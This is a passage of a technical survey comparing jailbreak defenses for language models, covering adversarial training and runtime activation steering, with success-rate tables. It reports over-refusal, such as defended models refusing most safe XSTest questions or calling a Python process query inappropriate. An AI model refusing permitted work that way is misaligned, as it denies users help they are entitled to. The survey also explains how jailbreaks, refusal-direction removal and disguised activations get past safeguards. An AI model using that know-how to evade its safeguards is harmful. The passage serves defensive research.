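In the toy example r was (3, 4), so the harmful activation (3, 6) becomes (0, 2), the same as the activation of one of the harmless prompts. The model has to learn to refuse using the remaining evidence of harm. Step 1 is necessary because the direction moves as the weights change. The coin flip in step 2 preserves ordinary refusals. Yu and colleagues tried removing the direction in a quarter, half, three quarters and all of cases. Removing it in half gave the best balance between safety with and without an attack.

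Training consisted of one pass over 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 XSTest examples. Longer training made the models overfit and raised the average attack success rate.

### Results on three models

The test used 400 harmful requests, and each ASR is averaged over the verdicts of three judge models. The baselines were plain refusal training on the same data, R2D2, LAT and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which disturbs the vectors entering the first layer. For LAT, Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released and did not retrain it on their own data. The table gives ASR and XSTest compliance in percent. Compliance is the share of safe questions answered, so higher is better.

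| | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 | 7.24 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 | 6.85 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 | 6.66 | 64.4 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 | 6.94 | 65.0 | 96.6 |
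| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 | 6.54 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 | 6.98 | 65.2 | 97.6 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.02 | 58.9 | 92.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 6.94 | 58.2 | 88.4 |
| **Gemma-7B** | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 6.60 | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 | 6.53 | 52.4 | 88.7 |

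ReFAT's largest lead is against the attack that removes the refusal direction. On Llama-3, that attack succeeded 10.4 percent of the time against ReFAT and 45.0 percent against LAT. ReFAT trains on this same disturbance, so the result mostly confirms that the training worked. The prompt-based attacks are a fairer comparison, and the two methods perform similarly against them. LAT did better against GCG (9.06 percent to ReFAT's 13.3) and worse against PAIR (20.7 to 11.5). Averaged over the four prompt-based attacks, the success rate on Llama-3 was 7.8 percent for ReFAT, 9.0 for LAT and 9.2 for CAT. Without any attack, Llama-3 trained with ReFAT gave more harmful answers than the model with plain refusal training.

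ReFAT reduced general ability only slightly. Llama-3 lost 0.26 points on MT-Bench after ReFAT and 0.39 after plain refusal training. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which should be refused. The three ReFAT models refused 0, 2 and 6.

When the attacker removes the refusal direction, Llama-3 trained with ReFAT often starts in the same chatty tone as the original model but then declines. The GCG prompts that still broke it tended to switch the conversation to another language or register. One suffix got it to answer in Italian, and another got it to give instructions in very casual English. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to computing the direction from standard English instructions, and suggest using a more varied set of prompts.

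### What the training costs

Yu and colleagues write that ReFAT is on average 1,700 times cheaper than R2D2 and 10 times cheaper than CAT and LAT, counting forward and backward passes. A backward pass computes the gradients. Their own counts per training step give smaller ratios:

| | Forward | Backward | Total | Relative to ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| LAT, CAT | 11 | 11 | 22 | 8.8 |
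| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 2,572 | 1,029 |

The 1,700 figure fits a count of forward passes alone (2,566 / 1.5 = 1,711). ReFAT still takes the least compute by a wide margin, since its only extra work is recomputing the direction. With batches of 32, the 64 prompts add two forward passes every four steps, or half a pass per step.

Pass counts also overstate the time saved. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

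### Fixed directions and random layers

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ReFAT's idea but changes how training removes the refusal direction. Its method, DeepRefusal, computes the direction only once, before training. On each pass it selects each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within the selected layers with probability 0.5, so about a quarter of the activations lose the direction. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to switch back to a refusal.

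On Llama-3-8B, training cut the success rate of prefilling from 86.8 to 0.4 percent, and that of removing the refusal direction from 92.5 to 0.2 percent. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, the attack that removes it succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. They report that the recomputed direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. Their 75.8 percent is much higher than Yu and colleagues' 10.4 percent, but the two tests differ. Yu and colleagues' version of the attack succeeded against the original Llama-3 only 53.3 percent of the time, and Xie and colleagues tested their own method with one part swapped, not ReFAT itself.

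The new refusal mechanism can still have its own direction that an attacker can remove. On a DeepRefusal version of Llama-2, attacks that removed the original model's refusal direction never succeeded, but attacks that removed a direction recomputed from the defended model succeeded 36.9 percent of the time. Code-style attacks succeeded on 73.5 percent of requests to the Mistral version, compared with 15.4 percent for circuit breakers.

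Over-refusal also rose with more disturbance, from 20 percent when training never removed the direction to 28.5 percent at the chosen removal probability of 0.5 and 49.5 percent when training always removed it. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 75.44 to 42.84. But 42.84 and the MMLU score listed with it are identical to their scores for circuit breakers on Mistral. Simko and colleagues measured 75 on GSM8K for Llama-3 with circuit breakers, so the 42.84 is probably a copying error.

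### Covering more kinds of attack

Several papers from 2026 argue that these methods train against too narrow a set of failures, but they disagree about which part is too narrow. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is the prompts. A defended model may resist an optimized suffix and still answer when the request is in the past tense or another language, because training disturbed only a small fixed set of requests. The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to it. Hu and colleagues generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, keep the 16 most effective and apply CAT to them.

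Hu and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks broke 94 percent of requests for LAT, 88 percent for CAT and 36 percent for DAT. Nearly all of the difference comes from one attack, which uses prompts from the same kind of diffusion model used to train DAT. It succeeded 94 percent of the time against LAT and 32 percent against DAT. On the other four attacks, LAT and DAT were within 7 percentage points of each other. Hu and colleagues have found a weakness in the older defenses, but the diffusion attack favors DAT because DAT was trained on diffusion prompts.

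*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that gives harder adversarial examples more influence on the loss and uses a similar amount of compute to CAT.

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods train the model against too narrow a range of harmful behavior. LAT pushes the model toward one fixed harmful answer, and ReFAT removes one direction from its activations, which tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages. Chen and colleagues therefore search for 64 disturbances at once, without a target answer.

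Each disturbance is a vector of fixed length, added at layer 10 to every token. The search measures the shift it causes in the activations at layer 20, averaged over 8 harmful prompts, and puts the 64 average shifts side by side in a matrix. It then maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 5 that both equal (3, 4) give a nuclear norm of about 7.07, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, give 10. After ten steps of this search, the model trains to refuse under the resulting disturbances and to answer harmless prompts as the original model would.

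Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks. They report the average StrongREJECT score, scaled here from 0 to 100, instead of an ASR. The table gives the mean score over the seven attacks and the percentage of OR-Bench prompts refused.

| | Qwen2.5-7B harm | Refusals | Llama-3-8B harm | Refusals | Mistral-7B harm | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 50.8 | 1.2 |
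| LAT | 10.2 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 29.9 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 18.1 | 6.7 | 32.3 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4 | 6.3 | 27.4 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 19.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The four older methods score nearly the same on every model. Much of the target-free method's lead comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that hides the request in code. On Llama-3, the other methods reduced the CodeChameleon score only from 22.3 to about 19, while target-free training reduced it to 8.3. Without CodeChameleon, target-free training and DAT are closer on Llama-3, at 3.5 and 4.2.

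An ablation on Qwen supports the argument about diversity. Training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat training with a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number, but they did not test 64 similar directions, so the improvement over a single direction could also come from using more directions.

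Chen and colleagues report that one disturbance takes 0.012 seconds, against 0.85 for LAT and 0.24 for ReFAT. A full set of 64 takes about 0.77 seconds, close to the time for one LAT search, but the LAT search needs roughly 64 times the activation memory. The disturbance strength is 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models. Chen and colleagues concede that adding vectors explores only straight-line changes around an activation, and that real jailbreaks may not be that simple.

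### Recovering after a bad start

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, object to training on a fixed refusal because it sets the model's probabilities along the words of that refusal and does not determine what the model does after it has started to comply. They found a sign of this in the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B. In 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, it produced only 268 different texts, and 99.66 percent of the replies were identical. When the attacker wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly. It occasionally complied, but mostly stopped or fell into loops.

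The method lets the model write its own answer to an attacked request. A frozen copy, given only the plain request, then computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. Training moves the attacked model's probabilities toward the copy's, including at points where the model has already begun to comply. The trained model still refused in a substantial share of cases after eight compliant tokens.

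On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 96 percent of requests against LAT, 47 percent against DAT and 8 percent against the new method. The new model had been trained against the same types of attack, but on different requests. The retest also showed that results depend heavily on how an attack is implemented. PAIR broke the released DAT model on 38 percent of requests in this test and 8 percent in Hu and colleagues' test.

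The trained models still refuse too much. Llama-3 fully answered 80 percent of XSTest's safe questions before this training and 44 percent after, and Qwen's rate fell from 84 to 31 percent. When asked how to end a Python process, the trained Qwen called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

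## The case for steering at runtime

A developer who finds that a trained defense refuses too much has to retrain, retest and redeploy the model. With runtime steering, the developer can lower the steering strength or turn steering off to restore the original model.

Building the edit is also quick, because it mostly involves running example prompts through the model and recording the activations. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) report in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, with most of that time spent searching for good settings. They also found that adding more examples soon stops helping, perhaps because the method relies on distinctions the model already makes. If so, steering can't supply a distinction the model lacks.

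Steering settings can differ from one request to the next. Lee and colleagues point out that medical advice may be harmful in one product and essential in another, such as a health chatbot. A provider could serve both products from one set of weights, with a rule that makes the model refuse medical questions everywhere except in the chatbot.

Runtime steering is of little use if the edit also disrupts harmless requests, so most work on it since 2024 has focused on keeping the edit away from them.

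### Adding a fixed vector

The simplest method adds the same vector at a chosen layer, whatever the prompt:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Suppose v is the refusal direction from the toy example, (3, 4), and α is 1. A jailbreak had moved one harmful request to (1, 2), where it scored only 2.2 along that direction. Steering moves it to (4, 6), which scores 7.2, so the model should refuse. But steering also moves the harmless prompt at (2, 0) to (5, 4), where one of the harmful prompts was.

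Changing α doesn't solve this. A small value may have no effect, and a large one can make the text incoherent. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) steered three models with a refusal vector on every prompt and tested them against seven jailbreak attacks. The vector stopped every attack on two of the models and 99.4 percent of attacks on the third, but the steered Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4 percent of XSTest's safe questions. A refusal vector can evidently stop these attacks, but it is hard to apply it only to harmful prompts.

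### Adding the vector only when a test is passed

Lee and colleagues proposed gated steering under the name conditional activation steering (CAST). It uses a second vector, the condition vector c, which captures what a class of prompts has in common. The code adds the refusal vector only if the activation is similar enough to c:

h' = h + f(s) · αv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

The similarity s is the cosine between h and its projection onto c (the part of h that lies along c), which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In the toy example, c is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold θ is 0.9. The harmful activations (3, 6) and (5, 4) have similarities of 0.98 and 0.97, so the code adds the refusal vector to them. The harmless activations (0, 2) and (2, 0) have similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, so the code leaves them unchanged. Once a prompt meets the threshold, the code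 adds the vector in every later forward pass.

Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function (tanh) to the projection. An automatic search then picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the test runs at layer 7 and triggers refusal when the similarity is below 0.048.

To compute the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues attached 100 typical refusing openings and 100 complying ones to 100 ordinary instructions, giving 10,000 pairs. The vector is the direction along which the activations of these pairs vary most. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in the 45 categories of Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. They paired each prompt with an instruction from Alpaca, a general set of harmless instructions.

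The main experiment used 450 unseen harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 unseen harmless ones from Alpaca. On all seven models, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. The table gives refusal rates in percent for three of the models.

| | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
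| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 2.0 percent of the harmless ones. The test was fairly easy, though. The harmful prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks, and came from the same 45 categories as the condition vector. The harmless ones were ordinary instructions, so few would have sounded dangerous.

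Lee and colleagues also built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They combined these into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or legal opinions". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse every topic except one, even topics missing from the training examples. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are harder to tell apart from other subjects. Rules that add refusal for some topics and remove it for others can conflict, which weakens the added refusals.

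A jailbreak can defeat the gate by making a harmful request look harmless. In the toy example, a jailbreak that moved the activation to (4, 1) would lower the similarity to 0.78, and the gate would apply no steering. The gate also applies the same push to every prompt that passes, even if some need more.

### Matching the strength to the input

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, set the strength separately for each input. They found that the further a jailbreak moves a request away from refusal, the harder they had to push to get a refusal. Their method has two terms:

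h' = h + λ_r · v_r + λ_c · v_c

The term with v_r pushes toward refusal, and the term with v_c pushes back toward answering. The strengths λ_r and λ_c depend on where the activation lies along two directions, a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. The refusal direction is the mean activation of harmful requests the model refuses minus the mean of harmful requests it answers. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation of harmless requests the model answers minus the mean of harmful requests it answers. The vector v_c is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the refusal direction, so both terms move the activation along the same line.

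To set λ_r, Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the model answers and measured how much steering each one needed before the model refused. They then fitted a line:

λ_r = w · (position along the refusal direction) + b

They fitted λ_c in the same way, using harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show why one direction isn't enough. Among prompts that the model answered, those from AutoDAN averaged −74.8 along the refusal direction and those from GCG averaged −26.4. XSTest's safe questions averaged −40.7, which is further from refusal than the GCG prompts, so a rule based on this position alone would push at least as hard on the safe questions. The two groups separate clearly along the harmfulness direction, at 18.4 for XSTest and −17.0 for GCG. As a result, λ_r is 0.08 for both, but λ_c is 0.32 for XSTest and only 0.01 for GCG. When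 Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance term, the share of safe questions that Llama answered fell from 97.8 to 74.4 percent, while its resistance to attack hardly changed.

They tested three models against seven attacks, including a role-play template called AIM, a cipher attack, and ReNeLLM, which can hide a request in code. They report the share of attacks each defense stopped, which the table converts to average ASR in percent.

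| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 55.4 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| CAST | 36.6 | 58.0 | 65.9 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 | 8.3 | 14.1 |

(The paper's printed average for the undefended Llama doesn't match its seven individual results, so the figure above comes from those.)

CAST made almost no difference on Qwen, and the cipher attack succeeded against it every time on all three models. Zhao and colleagues explain that CAST separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks imitate harmless ones. AdaSteer had some advantage in this comparison because Zhao and colleagues adjusted it on a small set of jailbreaks, which did not overlap with the test prompts.

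### A map that gives roughly zero on harmless activations

In AdaSteer, a harmless prompt comes through unharmed only if two fitted strengths nearly cancel. Sheng and colleagues instead designed an edit that almost disappears on harmless activations. Their method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a new steering vector from each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

Δ must map h to roughly zero when h comes from a harmless prompt and to roughly the refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful one. The method uses the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions at right angles to all of them.

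In the two-dimensional toy example, the harmless activations (0, 2) and (2, 0) cover the whole plane, so no direction is at right angles to both. Suppose each activation has a third entry, which is zero for harmless prompts. The harmless activations are then (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the harmful ones might be (3, 6, 2) and (5, 4, 2). The difference in means gives r = (3, 4, 2). The null space consists of the vectors whose first two entries are zero, and the projection onto it, P, keeps an activation's third entry and sets the others to zero:

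- Harmless: P(2, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0)
- Harmful: P(3, 6, 2) = (0, 0, 2)

A second matrix M then has to turn (0, 0, 2) into (3, 4, 2), which it can do by multiplying the third entry by 1.5, 2 and 1 to get the three entries of the output. The full map is Δ = MP. On any harmless activation, Δ gives M(0, 0, 0) = 0, so steering does nothing, however large λ is. On a jailbroken request at (1, 2, 1), Δ gives (1.5, 2, 1), which is half the refusal vector.

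In real models, activations from harmless prompts have at least a small component in nearly every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the directions in which a large sample of these activations has the smallest components, and treat those components as zero. As a result, the steering is only roughly zero on harmless prompts, and how close it gets depends on how well the sample covers what users will ask. They then find M by least squares, which has an exact formula and needs no gradient training.

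They tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions from AdvBench. Their seven attacks match those in the AdaSteer test, except that PAIR replaces an attack that translates requests into other languages. The table gives the average ASR in percent, computed from the results for each attack.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.6 | 79.4 | 75.3 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
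| CAST | 16.9 | 32.7 | 27.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

AlphaSteer protected models nearly as well as the fixed vector while keeping their scores on ordinary tasks near those of the original models. Its clearest failure was on Llama, where the cipher attack still succeeded 37 percent of the time. The null-space constraint limits what the map does to harmless activations, but it can't guarantee that every harmful activation has a component in the null space for the map to act on. In the toy example, a disguised request at (3, 6, 0) has no such component, so it would get no steering.

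CAST did much better here than in Zhao and colleagues' test. On Llama, the cipher attack succeeded against CAST 33 percent of the time here and 100 percent of the time in theirs. Each team has to choose CAST's condition vector and threshold, so a weak CAST baseline may be due more to those choices than to gating itself.

### Choosing a better vector

CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer largely take the refusal vector as given and change when or how strongly to apply it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, change the vector itself. A model stores many more concepts than its activations have entries, so each entry mixes several concepts, and steering one also disturbs others.

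A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to unmix them. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, called features, and then rebuilds h from the list:

- Encode: z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)
- Decode: ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned vectors. The function σ and a training penalty together set most features to zero for any given token, so each feature tends to represent something narrower than a single entry of h does. Assogba and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained to study these models. Their method, CC-Delta, has three steps.

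**Matching tokens.** They take a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak template, and compare features only on the words of the request. Comparing whole prompts would also pick up every feature related to the template's own words. For each feature, they average its values over the request's words in each prompt and subtract the jailbroken average from the plain one. For example, if features A, B and C average 4, 1 and 5 on the plain request and 1, 1 and 3 on the jailbroken one, the differences are 3, 0 and 2.

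**Filtering.** Assogba and colleagues first drop any feature that differs in more than 95 percent of the pairs, because a change that common probably reflects the style of the templates. They then use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each remaining feature's typical difference is nonzero. They correct for the number of tests because the smallest autoencoder has about 65,000 features, and testing each at the usual 5 percent level would flag more than 3,000 even if none mattered. Finally, they rank the surviving features by median difference divided by spread and keep the top n.

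**Shifting.** While the model runs, the code adds α times the average difference to the chosen features, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Because decoding is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, everything except the shift cancels:

h' = h + α · W_dec · (the average differences of the chosen features)

If only feature A survives, and its column in W_dec is (0.6, 0.8), then with α = 1 the method adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to every activation. Developers can compute this vector in advance, so they don't need the autoencoder when they serve the model. CC-Delta is therefore a fixed addition with a more carefully chosen vector. It has no gate, so it adds the same vector on harmless prompts.

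Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the features using five jailbreak templates, then tested the method against PAIR and twelve fixed attacks, seven of which were not among those five. On all four models, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability than adding an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the same layer, including on the unseen attacks and PAIR. The strongest mitigation usually needed tens to hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts that steered only a handful did badly. Stronger steering mainly made the models somewhat worse at following instructions exactly, as measured by IFEval.

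On Llama, removing either the token matching or the filter worsened the trade-off, and removing both produced a model that was safe but not very useful. Token matching did not help when Assogba and colleagues applied it to ordinary activations. It also requires the harmful request to appear word for word inside the jailbreak, so developers can't use it to choose features from attacks that rewrite the request.

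The number of features and α can be adjusted after deployment. In the same tests, latent adversarial training made three of the four models safer than CC-Delta could, but its balance between safety and ability was fixed once training ended.

### Requests hidden in ciphers and code

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, compared several runtime methods and concluded that a fixed vector works poorly against the cipher attack and ReNeLLM. They argue that researchers extract refusal vectors from requests in ordinary prose, while these attacks hide the request in encoded text or code. The table gives ASR in percent, again computed from the results for each attack. The average covers the same seven attacks Sheng and colleagues used.

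| | Llama-3.1-8B: cipher | ReNeLLM | Average | Qwen2.5-7B: cipher | ReNeLLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 72 | 50.6 | 99 | 96 | 79.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 100 | 37 | 23.0 | 74 | 27 | 52.9 |
| Surgical | 39 | 33 | 17.1 | 33 | 30 | 19.7 |
| BiPO | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| CAST | 33 | 4 | 16.9 | 67 | 0 | 32.7 |
| TruthFlow | 53 | 27 | 17.0 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 41 | 0 | 8.7 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
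| FineSteer | 7 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical both refine the refusal vector, then apply it to every prompt. Their results fit Weng and colleagues' account on Llama, but less well on Qwen. There, AutoDAN, an attack that uses ordinary prose, got past Jailbreak Antidote 96 percent of the time, while the ReNeLLM attack did so only 27 percent of the time.

BiPO is harder to reconcile with the claim. It also adds one vector to every prompt, though it learns that vector by optimization, and it stopped both attacks completely. So did Sheng and colleagues' unrefined refusal vector, but both vectors made Llama refuse most safe questions. A strong enough fixed vector can evidently stop encoded requests, but when developers weaken or trim it to spare harmless prompts, encoded requests seem to be among the first to get through. The comparison is also less independent than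 it looks, because the figures for Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and CAST are identical to those in Sheng and colleagues' paper.

FineSteer separates the decision to steer from the choice of vector. For the decision, Weng and colleagues find the few directions along which the activations of harmful requests vary most. They then measure how much of a new activation, after subtracting the average harmful one, lies in those directions:

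s = (squared length of the part in those directions) / (squared total length)

If that part is (2, 1) and the remainder has length 1, s is 5/6, or about 0.83. A request that scores above a threshold gets steering.

To build the vector, they take many pairs of a desired and an undesired answer, compute the difference in activations for each pair, and group similar differences. Each group's average becomes a prototype. A small trained network mixes the prototypes for each request and adds a correction. Replacing the mixture with one fixed vector raised the ReNeLLM attack's success rate on Qwen from 3 to 12 percent, compared with 96 percent on the undefended model. So the mixture helps, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

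Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimize a harmful prompt to score low on the gate. They tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Steering without a refusal vector

Another response to the variety of jailbreaks is to steer without a refusal vector. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales what one of the model's layers adds to the residual stream, using attention entropy as the signal. This entropy is near 0 when a layer's attention falls on a few tokens and near 1 when it spreads evenly.

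The code first records the average entropy over the last part of the prompt. As the model writes, it compares the entropy of recent tokens with that baseline and keeps a running score C between 0 and 1, which rises when attention stays more scattered than it was for the prompt. The score sets a multiplier for the layer's update on recent tokens:

h(l) = h(l−1) + ω · (a(l) + m(l)), where ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

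With β = 1.2 and C = 0.5, ω is 0.4, so the layer adds 40 percent of its usual update. With β = 3 and the same C, ω is −0.5, so the layer subtracts half of its usual update.

Dang and colleagues report that their defense protects Llama, Qwen and Gemma models better on average than seven other runtime defenses, with fewer refusals of safe prompts. It takes its baseline from each prompt, so it doesn't need a sample of harmful requests to build a direction. But the signal isn't specific to harm. They note that ordinary answers can also produce sustained rises in entropy, and they treat C as a control signal, not as a judgment of the request. The formula also doesn't steer the model toward refusal, so the defense relies on the rest of the model to refuse once the update shrinks.

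### Comparisons by other researchers

Most of these results come from the teams that built the winning method. Mitra (2026) attempted a broader test in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, comparing five approaches (including no defense, fixed steering, CAST and AlphaSteer) on seven models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

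The note keeps one theoretical argument. If a defense acts only when the activation at one layer falls outside a harmless reference, an attack that places the activation inside that reference won't trigger it, whether the defense checks once or at every token. For example, AlphaSteer's map leaves the toy request at (3, 6, 0) unchanged. The argument is close to true by definition, but whether attackers can write prompts that produce such activations is an open question. Mitra's evidence that prefilling does so came from the experiments that no longer count. As a remedy, Mitra proposes checking the activations again after the model has begun its answer. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returns while the model writes, which is a separate reason to try this.

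In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared fixed steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer by testing what happens close to a known failure. They ran 15,314 harmful prompts through eight open models and kept each model's 50 clearest cases of giving usable harmful help. The main comparison used four of those models, one from each developer, with the much larger Llama-4-Scout as a check.

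For each failure, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Five copy the request's structure with a harmless purpose, and five use its dangerous words in a harmless question. For example, a request for instructions to silence a pistol might lead to a question about the law on silencers. The steered model gets one score for refusing the original and its harmful variants, and another for not refusing the ten harmless prompts.

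Methods that reliably stopped the harmful variants could still make the model refuse many similar but harmless prompts, even when MMLU barely changed. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so a gate can avoid triggering on them and still trigger on a harmless question that shares a harmful request's wording. Each model has its own set of failures, so the scores are better for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

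## The view that the two are nearly the same operation

Runtime steering and retraining both change the same activations, so some researchers treat steering and weight-based defenses as two ways of storing one kind of edit. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum from temporary prompts, through activation vectors, to permanent weights.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put this view into one formula. Most steps inside a model multiply a vector z by a matrix W, and some also add a constant vector b, called a bias. An edited step computes

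(W + m₁ΔW)z + (b + m₂Δb)

where ΔW and Δb are the changes and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Fine-tuning can change both W and b, a LoRA adapter changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b.

They then applied each type of edit at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, pushing the models toward traits such as power-seeking. All three types of edit gave curves of the same shape. As the multiplier grew, the model's preference for the trait rose in a straight line and then leveled off. Its ability to write valid text was highest when the multiplier was near zero and fell on either side. But this comparison covers edits to a single layer, and RR trains an adapter across many layers.

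### A constant vector is a bias

The last step of the MLP has the form Wz + b, so steering with a vector αv at every token gives

h'(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + Wz + b + αv

The last two terms are both constant, so a model whose bias is b + αv computes the same h'(l) without any steering code. Every later layer then receives the same input, so the answer is the same.

Suppose that, for a jailbroken request, h(l−1) + a(l) is (0, 1), Wz is (1, 1) and b is zero. The activation after the layer is (1, 2), and steering with (3, 4) moves it to (4, 6). If the developer sets b to (3, 4) instead, the MLP outputs (4, 5), and the sum is again (4, 6). Both methods also shift harmless prompts by (3, 4), so the bias causes the same over-refusal. Llama models have no bias at this step, so a developer has to add one, and the software that runs the model has to support it.

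*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) states that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". This is true of weight matrices, because a matrix's output scales with its input. A change to W that adds (3, 4) when z is (1, 1) adds (6, 8) when z is (2, 2). A bias can absorb the offset because it adds the same vector whatever the input is. The paper therefore contradicts this view only if "weights" includes biases.

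*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes another difference. BitFit, which trains only a model's biases, usually adds the bias before a layer's output joins the residual stream, while a steering vector is added afterward. This changes the gradients, so the two methods may learn different vectors. Once a vector is trained, adding it before or after that point has the same effect, as long as nothing reads the stream in between.

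Some methods that look more complicated also reduce to a bias. CC-Delta, for example, uses an autoencoder, but its edit equals adding one precomputed vector. Assogba and colleagues compared the autoencoder version with the vector addition on four models, at about 15,800 token positions each, and found an average relative difference below 2 parts in 10 million.

### Removing a direction is an edit to the matrices

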